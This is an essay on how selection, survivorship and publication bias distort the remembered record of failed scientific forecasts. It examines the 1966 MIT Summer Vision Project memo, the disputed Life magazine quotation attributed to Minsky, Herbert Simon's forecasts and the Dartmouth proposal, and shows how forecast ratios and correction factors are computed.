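# Selection and survivorship bias in the remembered record of failed scientific predictions

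## Why past forecasts are collected, and how a sample of them becomes biased

Scientists and engineers often predict in public when a hard problem will be solved, and many of these forecasts fail. Lists of the failures circulate in magazines, on websites and in research papers, usually to argue that experts who promised a result within twenty years were wrong, so today's experts deserve less belief when they promise something similar. This argument generalizes about experts from a sample of their past statements, so its strength depends on how those statements got into the sample.

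Critics of the artificial intelligence industry often cite failed forecasts as a reason to doubt new ones. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compared two of Musk's forecasts. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026, he forecast superhuman performance at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus doubted the second forecast partly because of the first. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecasting paper, cites failed predictions about self-driving cars from 1958 and 2016. In a scholarly version of the argument, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared 95 dated forecasts and found that the experts' dates looked no different from non-experts' dates or from the dates in forecasts that had already failed.

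Funders care about the question because they must decide how much to spend on problems that may take five years or a hundred to solve. Muehlhauser (2016) studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to learn whether the organisation should adjust its own expectations to correct for earlier over-optimism. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked more broadly how to prioritise work when nobody knows the chance of success. His examples include fusion reactors and the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics.

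People can also use past forecasts to argue the opposite. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in such contests) gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system won gold in July 2025.

### Forecast ratios and correction factors

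The forecast ratio is the time an event took divided by the time forecast for it. If an engineer gave a device 10 years and it took 30, the ratio is 3. Any ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too early. A correction factor is the number by which someone multiplies a new forecast to allow for the errors of past ones, and is usually an average forecast ratio. With a correction factor of 3, a new forecast of 20 years becomes 60. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, applied a loose correction factor of between 1 and 3 to the leaders of AI companies, writing that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

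The exact ratio can be calculated only after the event has happened. Until then, statisticians call the forecast censored. If the engineer's device still does not exist after 50 years, the ratio is at least 5, but its final value is unknown. A resolved forecast has a known outcome, so anyone can score it.

### Three kinds of bias

Selection bias is the error that arises when a case's chance of entering the sample depends on what is being measured. Investment funds are an example. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues ranked American share funds by their returns over the five years to December 2020 and followed them for five more. In those next five years, 23% of the worst quarter closed or merged into other funds, compared with 10% of the best quarter. According to InvestmentNews' *More than 20% of mutual funds shuttered over last five years*, fund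 companies are happy to get rid of poorly performing funds because those funds' records disappear, even in a merger. An investor who looks up the ten-year record of every fund on sale today therefore sees too few of the bad ones, and the average return looks better than a buyer ten years ago could have expected.

Survivorship bias is the form of selection bias in which only the cases that lasted are available to count. Publication bias arises earlier, because people are more likely to voice or print some expectations than others. For example, a fund manager might write to the newspapers about his hopes for a good year but keep his fears of a bad one to himself.

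Ganti and colleagues avoid survivorship bias in fund tables by ranking all the funds that existed at each date, including those that later vanished. Such a list, fixed without regard to outcomes, is a sampling frame. Scientific American's *How the Survivor Bias Distorts Reality* reports that the economist Gary Smith wanted the same approach in *Good to Great*, a business bestseller whose author picked 11 companies out of 1,435 after they had beaten the market over 40 years and then looked for what they had in common. Smith wanted the companies chosen from a list at the start of the period, using criteria that didn't depend on later results. From 2001 through 2012, six of the 11 did worse than the market.

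Formal models of difficulty have the same problem. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers a problem that remains unsolved after an amount of effort *z*. Under complete ignorance about the scale of the difficulty, the total effort required follows a Pareto distribution, so the chance that it exceeds *x* is (*z*/*x*)^α. The exponent α sets the thickness of the tail. Doubling the total effort gives a 50% chance of success if α is 1 and about 29% if α is 0.5. The model doesn't determine α, so the paper suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. But that sample excludes problems that remain open after a century of work, so an estimate based on it alone will tend to put α too high and make the next problem look too easy.

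Tables of fund performance leave out funds that failed. The remembered record of forecasts usually has the opposite bias and contains too many failures, because a forecast may be remembered for having failed.

### How forecasts get lost or changed

People write down few of their expectations about the future. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contained no view on how soon the field would reach human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do (definitions vary). He thought it possible that most early researchers were more sceptical than the famous optimists and had less motive to write about it. The earliest survey he knew of, from 1972, gives this some support. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than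 that. But researchers had already begun to lose faith in the field's early promises by then, so the survey is weak evidence of what people privately thought in 1960.

Surveys collect views that people would not otherwise state. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, jokes that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts whom a researcher asked in 2016 to predict it. Unsolicited predictions come more often from optimists. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

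Sceptics who do speak up often omit a date. At a panel discussion in 1961, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually read faster than people, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait. Pierce gave no estimate of his own and said he did not know what was going to happen. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Pierce and Shannon look sensible in hindsight, but neither can appear in a table of forecast ratios because neither gave a number from which to calculate one.

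A stated forecast enters the record only if someone writes it down. Reporters favour bold forecasts and well-known forecasters, both of which are associated with poor accuracy. For a book published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered expert predictions on 82,361 questions. According to the Journal of Accountancy's summary, the experts whom the media sought out did even worse than their less visible colleagues, and Tetlock explained this by linking fame to overblown forecasts. Marcus complains that most technology reporters repeat Musk's predicted dates without looking at his earlier ones. Researchers can also introduce bias when they collect forecasts. Muehlhauser suspected heavy bias in one set of 65 AI forecasts because most had been easy for the collectors to find.

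Few recorded forecasts are ever checked against what happened. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes accuracy assessments of long-term technology forecasts as almost non-existent; the overwhelming majority of assessments stop at three to five years. Some forecasters also postpone the predicted date before anyone checks. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020) recounts how the economist Paul Samuelson, in successive editions of his textbook from 1961, kept postponing the year in which the Soviet economy would overtake the American. By 1980 he had moved it to between 2002 and 2012 without acknowledging the earlier miss. Because each edition showed a forecast that was still open, readers could find the failures only by comparing editions, and they mainly do that for famous forecasters.

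The date on which forecasts are checked can also bias the sample, in either direction. Until an event happens, only forecasts that put it too early can be proved wrong. In 1993, the scientists who had said "within 20 years" in the 1972 survey were already wrong, while those who had said "more than 50" could not yet be proved wrong. A historian who counted failed forecasts that year would have found only optimistic ones.

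Once events start to happen, the bias can reverse. In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated a perfect forecaster who knew the true probability that each of 100,000 events would occur by its deadline. When scored before all the deadlines had passed, this forecaster appeared to underestimate almost every event's probability, because events that happened early were already in the data while those still pending were not. Lehmann then found that 35 of 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus had deadlines that had not yet passed. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

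Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Independent checkers have since verified the proof. If it is counted as AI's work, the forecast ratio is under 0.07. The miss is real and very large, but events in the same survey that are running late cannot be scored yet, so a tally made now would lean towards the ones that came early.

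Retelling filters forecasts more strictly than any of these, because people repeat only forecasts that make a point. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, and added that the 15 years this left for people and computers to work in partnership "may be 10 or 500". This makes a poor anecdote because no later date could prove it wrong. People repeat forecasts that were confident and mistaken. Boys Who Cried AI, an online catalogue, attaches a note headed "Why incorrect" to its closed entries. The mistakes are not always optimistic, however. Around half the entries in a 2026 Quartz list of 20 famous failures underrate a new invention, such as the telephone, the aeroplane, the motor car or the personal computer. A writer who wants to show that experts promise too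 much has to leave those out, which adds further selection.

Forecasts also lose their conditions and ranges as people repeat them, leaving only a date. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone built one in the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. This is a conditional forecast, one that applies only if a stated condition is met, and its range is about 13 to 30 years. Shortened to "twenty years", it becomes an unconditional forecast for 1979. Careful researchers also have to simplify some forecasts. *AI timeline predictions* describes a collection of 257 statements, of which 95 "could be construed" as giving dates for human-level AI, and very few of those gave a probability for a particular year.

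Finally, a remark may be credited to the wrong person. *Churchillian Drift*, from A Way with Words, gives the definition by the quotation scholar Nigel Rees, who coined the term for the process by which a more famous person gets credit for someone else's remark. Langworth's *Churchillian (or Yogi Berra) Drift* names Churchill's friend F. E. Smith as the most likely source of one line credited to Churchill. Such misattribution is especially damaging in a collection of failed forecasts, because the argument depends on the speaker's standing. A wrong guess by an unknown engineer proves little, but it seems to discredit a whole profession when it is credited to a company chairman or a Nobel laureate. In the extreme case the quotation is apocryphal, and nobody has found an original source for it. Quartz opens its list by stating as fact that the chairman of IBM said the world had a market for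 perhaps five computers, and calls the quotation disputed only further down.

### False anecdotes and unrepresentative ones

These stages produce two separate faults. Shortening a forecast or reassigning it to another speaker makes an individual anecdote false, because the named speaker said something more guarded or never said it at all. Silence, patchy recording, uneven checking and selective retelling make a set of anecdotes unrepresentative, even if each one is accurate. People who argue about old forecasts often treat a finding about one fault as if it settled the other.

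Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big "AI Takeover" Come at a Cost* (2021) repeats a 1970 remark that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. A magazine had attributed the remark to Minsky, but Muehlhauser found that Minsky vehemently denied making it. If Minsky was right, the remark should be removed from the list of failed predictions. Removing it would not show that AI researchers of the time were cautious, since Muehlhauser, who knew of the denial, still placed the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He based this on statements he had read in context, including Good's 1962 guess that an explosive machine-driven advance in science would come in 1978.

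The converse error is more common. A writer traces each quotation to a dated page, confirms the wording, and concludes that experts are habitually too optimistic. Authentic quotations show that forecasting errors occur and how large they can be, but not how often they occur, because the list doesn't include the total number of forecasts made. Ten failures would be a damning record out of 12 forecasts but an excellent one out of 1,000.

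Archival work can settle whether a quotation is genuine, but judging whether it is typical requires a sampling frame, a list of the forecasts it could have been drawn from, and for most of the history of science nobody kept one. Armstrong and Sotala partly addressed this by drawing on a systematic search of the literature, which largely avoids the bias toward forecasts that people retell. Such a search still can't recover forecasts that people never published.

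## The Summer Vision Project of 1966

One of the best-known stories about overconfident scientists comes from computer vision, the study of how to make computers interpret images. In the story, Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave the problem to an undergraduate in 1966 and expected a solution by the end of the summer. The laboratory's plan for that summer, some notes on the programs, and several later progress reports survive, so anyone can check the story against them.

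### How people tell the story

A popular version of the story appears in xkcd's 2014 webcomic *Tasks*, in which Minsky tells "a couple of undergrads" to program a computer to identify the objects in front of a camera and thinks they will "have the problem solved by the end of the summer". In July 2016 Chris Sweeney told a mailing list at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that MIT had thought object recognition "simple enough that it was assigned to undergraduates as a summer project". *The summer vision project* (Jayatilaka, 2023) linked to the plan and correctly credited it to Seymour Papert, but still called it a plan "to solve most open problems in computer vision" that summer, and added that it was still incomplete after 57 years. That is fair as a comment on computer vision as a whole, but the most ambitious objects Papert listed were things like tools and cups, which ordinary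 software could recognise well before 2023.

The story also appears in textbooks. Szeliski (2011) writes in *Computer Vision* that Minsky asked one undergraduate, Gerald Jay Sussman, to spend the summer connecting a camera to a computer and "getting the computer to describe what it saw". Szeliski took this wording from Margaret Boden's 2006 history of cognitive science, and his footnote gives Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of artificial intelligence as her source. Crevier's book, the earliest of the three, came out 27 years after the summer of 1966. The later two accounts depend on Crevier's, though a reader who finds the story in all three books may take them as independent confirmations.

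Szeliski tells the story in his main text but corrects it in a footnote, where he notes that Papert wrote the plan and that it involved "a whole cohort of students".

Matthew Turk sent Sweeney a fuller correction within the hour. Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, recalled Minsky telling a class he attended that the group was "not so naïve". Minsky said that the project had a specific, early goal, and that the laboratory put Sussman in charge to bring in fresh eyes and shake things up. This confirms the part of the legend in which an undergraduate led the project. But it is a second-hand account of what Minsky remembered, and Minsky had an obvious interest in looking less foolish. He had also called his own memory "as treacherous as anyone's" in *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, his 1983 preface to the laboratory's early memos. Papert's plan is better evidence of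 what the group intended, because he wrote it before anyone knew how the work would turn out.

### Papert's memo of 7 July 1966

Papert was a mathematician who ran the laboratory jointly with Minsky. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) proposed using the group's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". Papert chose the task partly because people could work on pieces of it separately. He also hoped the combined system would be complex enough to be "a real landmark" in pattern recognition. He set the structure only for a first phase, lasting until "some point in July", and invited everyone to help plan the second.

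The system would start from a picture taken by a vidisector, an electronic camera that measured the brightness of selected points. Papert set three goals for it:

- **Figure-ground analysis:** divide the picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos".
- **Region description:** work out the shape and surface properties of each region. Papert thought this inseparable in practice from figure-ground analysis.
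- **Object identification:** name each object by matching it with a vocabulary of known objects.

For July he wanted the programs to analyse scenes containing only balls, cylinders and bricks. The objects would not overlap, each face would have a single colour or texture, and the background would be uniform. In August the team would first handle similar objects with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing and coloured bands, or a cylindrical battery. It would then move on to objects like tools and cups.

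Papert divided the programming among 11 people. Speciner, working with Gosper, would write functions to measure colour and texture, starting from three brightness readings taken through coloured filters. Simpson's programs would select the functions that suited the scene. Sussman would write the part that found connected regions with a constant surface, and Leslie Lamport the part that recorded which areas the system had examined and requested more regions until it had enough. They would also build a file listing each region's size, boundary points and neighbours.

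Sussman took on the next job, tracing the outline of each region, in consultation with Greenblatt and Gosper. White, Geffner and Simpson would split the outlines into straight and curved segments. Benjamin and Speciner were responsible for shading and highlights. Henneman, Guzman and Sussman would write the final part, which compared the results with models of known objects. Papert gave a cylinder as an example. One visible face has a smooth convex outline. The other has four sides, alternately straight and curved, with each opposite pair parallel. The program would report a cylinder if a region list fitted this pattern.

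The legend and the memo agree about the place, the summer and Sussman's involvement, but about little else:

| | The legend | Papert's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the task | Minsky, in most versions | Papert, who did not mention Minsky |
| Who would do it | One undergraduate, or a few | 11 named people, with Sussman as coordinator |
| Scope | Object recognition in general, or all of computer vision | Part of a visual system, starting with simple solids on a plain background |
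| Date | Solved by the end of the summer | Subgoals for July and August, with no estimate of the chance of reaching them |

The legend is also wrong about the camera, because nobody needed to spend the summer of 1966 connecting one to a computer. Minsky's *Television Camera-To-Computer Adapter*, dated January 1965, 18 months before the project, describes a newly completed device that connected any standard closed-circuit camera to the laboratory's PDP-6 computer. A simple program could then put a digital image in the machine's memory.

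The change of author fits a common pattern, in which stories are reattributed to more famous people. Minsky was the better known of the two men, and people already associated him with other bold forecasts. Still, the memo can't show what Minsky said to Sussman in conversation. He may have made an offhand remark about getting a computer to describe what it saw, and Crevier's version may come from that. The memo shows only that the laboratory's project had many more staff and a much narrower scope than the one in the story.

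### What the team wrote that summer

Several documents from the following months record what the team produced. In August 1966 the laboratory issued a memo on a line-finding program by Greenblatt and Holloway. *Figure Boundary Description Routings for the PDP-6 Vision Project* (White, 1966), issued a month later, described programs that turned the camera's output into mathematical descriptions of the boundaries around objects. The programs found the straight line or conic curve that best fitted a sequence of points along a curve, and produced a list of these segments for each boundary. This is close to the job Papert had given White in July. White called the work a "step in the direction" of computer vision.

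*Summer Vision Programs* (Lamport, 1966) followed in October and ran to 25 pages. Its abstract starts from a scene already stored in the computer as a square array of points. Lamport later became famous for his work on distributed computing and won the Turing Award. In a note on the memo, he says that he spent the summer of 1966 programming in Lisp for a vision project at MIT. He does not remember the document, but says it appears to describe the programs he wrote. He considers it of no technical interest except as proof that he was already writing precise documentation.

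Lamport has no stake in the legend, which makes his note stronger evidence against it. He remembers a summer programming job on a larger project, and his memo confirms that someone other than Sussman wrote a substantial part of the code. Neither his abstract nor White's mentions a program that could name an object. Someone may still have written one, since Minsky recalled that project after project in those years "left no written trace". But the laboratory's later reports also suggest that object identification took much longer than a summer.

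### When the laboratory reached the goals

The laboratory first succeeded with bricks. *The tricky challenge of making machines that see*, which MIT Technology Review first published under another title in July 1968, reports that the laboratory had combined a computer, a television camera and a mechanical arm into a system that recognised blocks of various sizes and shapes. The system could find blocks on a table, sort them by size or stack them into a tower without step-by-step instructions. So at most two years after the memo, the laboratory had a machine that could handle one of the three kinds of object in the memo's July subgoal.

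*1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), which covers some work up to February 1970, gives the clearest account of what worked next. By then the group had a complete chain of programs. The first turned a camera picture into lines and regions. Guzman's program, SEE, then grouped the regions into solid bodies, and a program by Patrick Winston recognised particular types of object, such as wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks. For solids with flat faces, the laboratory had therefore met all three of Papert's general goals within about three and a half years.

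The system went beyond the July subgoal in one respect. The subgoal had excluded overlapping objects, but SEE could separate blocks that partly hid each other. It looked at the corners where lines met. A Y-shaped corner was evidence that the three faces around it belonged to one body, and an arrow-shaped corner linked two faces. A T usually meant that one object was passing behind another, so it linked nothing. The program first grouped faces joined by several links, then divided the faces with weaker links among these groups.

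Curved objects were harder. Minsky and Papert gave no balls or cylinders as examples of what Winston's program could recognise. A program by Berthold Horn could reconstruct the surface of a sphere from its shading, assuming the sphere had a uniform colour and the light came from a compact source. But this is a different task from picking out a ball in a scene and naming it.

Vision systems still could not handle the August extensions. Minsky and Papert listed textures, decorations, reflections and shadows among the difficulties any vision system had to overcome, and a cigarette pack on a cluttered table would present most of these. Lawrence Krakauer was still developing a system for scenes such as a bowl of fruit. Even finding the edges of objects remained a problem, and Minsky and Papert called the history of attempts "long and inconclusive".

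The laboratory's next funding request, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970), still had a separate heading for vision. A little over a year later, *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972) named a "blocks world" as one of the laboratory's two main experimental settings, along with children's stories. If the laboratory's programs had been able to recognize tools and cups, its experiments would probably have moved on to them, though researchers also like simple settings for their own sake.

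### Was the plan too optimistic?

The July subgoal was demanding but had some basis in earlier work. Larry Roberts had finished an MIT doctoral thesis on the subject in 1963, a year Turk considers a better birth date for computer vision than 1966. Roberts showed how a computer could obtain a three-dimensional description from the edges in a photograph if it assumed that the objects matched models it already had, according to University of Illinois course slides from 2023. Given this result, a team of 11 could reasonably hope three years later to make progress with bricks on a plain background.

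The goals for August are much harder to defend. Papert allowed less than eight weeks to turn an outline into a program that could handle printed packaging, and then tools and cups. More than three years later, his laboratory was still struggling with the first steps. It would have been odd to list these tasks for August if he had thought they were years away, although he did not promise success, and a supervisor of summer workers has good reason to list more tasks than they can finish.

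The project had a design problem as well as a shortage of time. In 1969 Minsky and Papert wrote that most past attempts to analyse scenes by computer had been "rather fruitless", and they blamed the fixed series of stages that nearly all of them had used, from cleaning up the image to finding features, grouping them and identifying objects. Errors accumulated from stage to stage until the final result was chaotic. A program often can't determine whether a faint line is a real edge without a guess about what the object is. Papert's 1966 plan had much the same order of stages, although he did want rules at the identification stage to be able to call on any other part of the system. More programmers or a longer summer would not have fixed this. The group needed a design in which guesses about the objects could send the program back to look again for particular edges.

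This misjudgement was common in the field. Szeliski writes that some early researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon expected vision to be an easy step on the way to harder problems such as reasoning and planning. Horn wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Science of Image Understanding* that image analysis had turned out not to be a simple extension of a well-known branch of computer science or optics. The critics who tell the story are therefore right that pioneers of artificial intelligence underestimated vision, but wrong about how much Papert expected from one summer, the detail that makes the story funny.

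### What forecast ratio could the memo give?

A forecast ratio requires a predicted date, and Papert gave only targets. If we nevertheless treat the end of July as his forecast for the first subgoal, the team had 24 days. The magazine article on the block-stacking machine appeared about two years later, which gives a ratio of about 30 for bricks. The true ratio may be lower, because the machine may have been working for some time before the article appeared. Including balls and cylinders would raise it. The team had 55 days for the August extensions, which were still unfinished in February 1970, after about 1,300 days. That forecast was therefore still censored at that point, with a ratio of at least 24.

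These ratios are large mainly because the time allowed was so short. If Papert had put the same July subgoal in a two-year grant proposal, the ratio for bricks would have been about 1, with no change in what the laboratory achieved. One such ratio can also distort an average. A ratio of 30 averaged with nine forecasts that came true exactly on time gives a correction factor of 3.9. The legend gives a ratio of over 300, if the task was the whole of computer vision and people were still working on it half a century later, as xkcd has it.

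The memo is therefore better evidence about how research groups plan their work than about how well they forecast, and it doesn't belong in a table of forecast ratios. A fair study of planning would also need the summer plans that succeeded.

The laboratory did make a forecast about vision that can go in such a table. In their report for the year to June 1968, Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected "some time in 1969" to show the computer a structure of children's blocks and have it build a working copy. By 1970 the machine could do this with simple structures such as a bridge. If they wrote the forecast in the second half of 1968 and succeeded as late as December 1970, the ratio is between 1.7 and 2, taking the end of 1969 as the predicted date. None of the retellings quoted above mentions this forecast.

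## What Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky predicted

Two of the most quoted early AI forecasts are attributed to Minsky and to Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. With Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in logic and is often called the first AI program. He later shared the Turing Award with Newell and won the Nobel Prize in economics, which makes people more likely to retell his mistakes.

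Some of the famous forecasts are more reliable as quotations than others. Minsky denied making the most extreme one. Writers have shortened others, including a sentence of Simon's and the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and the shortened versions contain promises their authors did not make. The rest are quoted accurately, and they turned out to be wrong.

### The Life magazine quotation

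In *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), a Life magazine feature about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, the journalist Brad Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then start to educate itself and would be a genius within a few months. *This week in The History of AI*, an online column, still repeats the quotation and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog".

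Muehlhauser collected the evidence about Minsky's denial. Crevier's history reports that Minsky denounced the article in a letter when he saw it, and Pamela McCorduck's history of AI mentions a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up". Muehlhauser asked whether anyone still had a copy of the rebuttal. Without it, there is only second-hand evidence of what Minsky objected to in 1970.

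Bert Raphael, one of the scientists who led the robot project, gave McCorduck a harsher account. Darrach's article opens with him following the robot down a corridor and watching it push a ramp against a platform, roll up it and knock off a block. According to Raphael, the team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". He also said many of the direct quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context.

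Readers can check some of the article's errors without relying on anyone's memory. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that, with suitable equipment and instructions, the robot could travel about the moon for months without a signal from earth, collecting rocks and laying planks across crevices, but Crevier wrote that it "could barely negotiate straight corridors". Minsky and Raphael had reasons to disown an article that embarrassed their field, but these errors make their complaints credible.

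Darrach was more careful than the people who quote him. He wrote that he had checked Minsky's timetable with other AI researchers, many of whom thought it somewhat wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply. He added that many computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, dismissed talk of autonomous machines as "cybernetic hoopla". Even if Minsky said everything attributed to him, Darrach presented him as more optimistic than his colleagues.

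Minsky's actual expectations in 1970 are harder to establish. In the 1997 interview he remembered believing in "realism", which he summed up with a line from his fellow AI pioneer John McCarthy, that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not trace this view to 1970. The earliest evidence he found was from 1977 for McCarthy saying something similar, and from 1981 for Minsky endorsing it. By then the field had been through several years of disappointment, and Minsky may have attributed his later caution to his younger self.

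Evidence from the time suggests that Minsky was optimistic, but less so than Darrach reported. In 1967 he had written that researchers would substantially solve the problem of AI "within a generation". In early 1970 his laboratory was still struggling with tasks as basic as finding the edges of objects in a picture. If the Life quotation is accurate, he cut his forecast from a generation to a few years despite these difficulties.

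The quotation's printed source is easy to find, but Darrach may not have reported Minsky accurately, and that is reason enough to leave it out of any calculation. Including it would also have a large effect, because 56 years have passed since 1970. For a forecast of three to eight years, the ratio of elapsed to predicted time would be at least 7 and perhaps more than 18, well above that of any other forecast in this section.

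### Simon on "any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". AGIRecord's *simon-1965*, an entry in the Boys Who Cried AI catalogue, gives a version of this sentence without its context. It dates the forecast to 1965, citing a later Simon book, and marks it wrong because no machine could do arbitrary human work by 1985. American Heritage (2001) also says Simon promised such machines by 1985. Muehlhauser dates the forecast to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980.

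Both versions omit Simon's first word, "Technologically". His next sentence begins "Economically", and the contrast is the point of the passage. Simon was using comparative advantage to explain how employers would divide work between people and machines. Under this economic principle, each worker or machine takes the tasks at which its relative advantage is greatest, or its relative disadvantage smallest. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a short RAND Corporation paper, makes the similar point that once programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between man and computer depends less on feasibility and more on economics.

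Simon gave an example in another 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which the economist Richard Langlois examined in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002). Simon supposed that computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic, but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms would then employ fewer bookkeepers per thousand staff and more stenographers, even though the computer was better at both jobs. In the passage containing the famous sentence, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as driving earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unusual problem and dealing with customers face to face.

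Muehlhauser thought this context made it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI. But the passage is compatible with machines that can do everything because, as the stenographers show, people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines outperform them in every job.

The corporation essay suggests Simon did mean something close to that. He wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He also wrote that it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving abilities within ten years. His main reservation was about the body, because he thought engineers were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs".

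Restoring the passage therefore shows that Simon did not predict machines would put everyone out of work by 1980. His forecast about technology barely changes, because he did predict that machines would be able to do all the work by then. They still cannot after 66 years, so the forecast ratio is at least 3.3.

Simon's forecast about jobs has proved much more accurate. He expected automation to move people out of routine tasks and into maintenance, management, design and personal service, and Langlois judged that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well". Langlois admired Simon, but few people would dispute that service work has grown. Retellers who cut the sentence short leave out this successful forecast. They also overlook a worse one, that machines would match the brain's problem-solving abilities within ten years, which was bolder than predicting that they could do all human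 work within twenty.

### What the Dartmouth proposal promised

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon, 1955) called for ten men to work for two months in the summer of 1956. It listed four problems: getting machines to use language, to form abstractions and concepts, to solve kinds of problems then reserved for people, and to improve themselves. The four proposers thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" in at least one of these over the summer. The proposal is nonetheless commonly paraphrased as a plan for ten men to solve artificial intelligence in one summer.

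The proposal also makes a much larger, undated claim. The four men would work from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The paraphrase applies the summer plan's deadline to this conjecture, creating a forecast that nobody made.

The actual forecast is too vague to score. The Logic Theorist could count as a significant advance in solving problems reserved for people, but Simon had announced it to his students in January 1956, before the workshop began. McCarthy said at a conference in 2006 that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations, mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". He had evidently hoped for more than the proposal forecast, but we can't tell from it how much more.

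The proposal's remark about hardware is a stronger sign of the founders' overconfidence than the length of their summer workshop, though it is harder to joke about. McCarthy and his colleagues conceded that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Minsky still took this idea seriously in 1961, when he told a panel that an IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

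### Genuine forecasts that failed

Simon's forecast about chess needs no correction to its wording. He made it in a 1957 talk to operations researchers, written with Newell and published the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon warned that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he was describing, then made four predictions for the next ten years:

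- A computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The forecast was for ten years and the win took 40, a ratio of 4. A strict scorer might not count the win, since *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, posted online in October 1997, notes that the match was not for the official title. Simon accepted the result as a test of his forecast. Gobet's 2001 obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, recalls that Simon was pleased by Deep Blue's victory but disappointed that it depended on brute-force calculation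 instead of the selective search he had studied in people. Gobet gave the time taken as "30 years rather than 10", a small slip that would reduce the ratio to 3.

Simon put the error in his 1957 forecast at "a factor of four" before the match. In *Herbert A. Simon* (Stewart, 1994), an interview for Omni magazine, he said that a computer would need 40 years from that forecast to become world champion, which meant 1997. This was a new forecast, looking about three years ahead, and its ratio of actual to predicted time was about 1. People who quote the 1957 forecast have little reason to mention the later one, because it came true.

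Simon also gave Stewart an excuse for the first forecast. He said he had found chess programming so exciting that he expected effort on it to increase enormously, which did not happen. If he had stated this as a condition in 1957, a scorer could have set the forecast aside when effort did not increase. But the only condition he stated was about the rules. Hardly any forecast can fail if scorers accept conditions that forecasters add afterwards.

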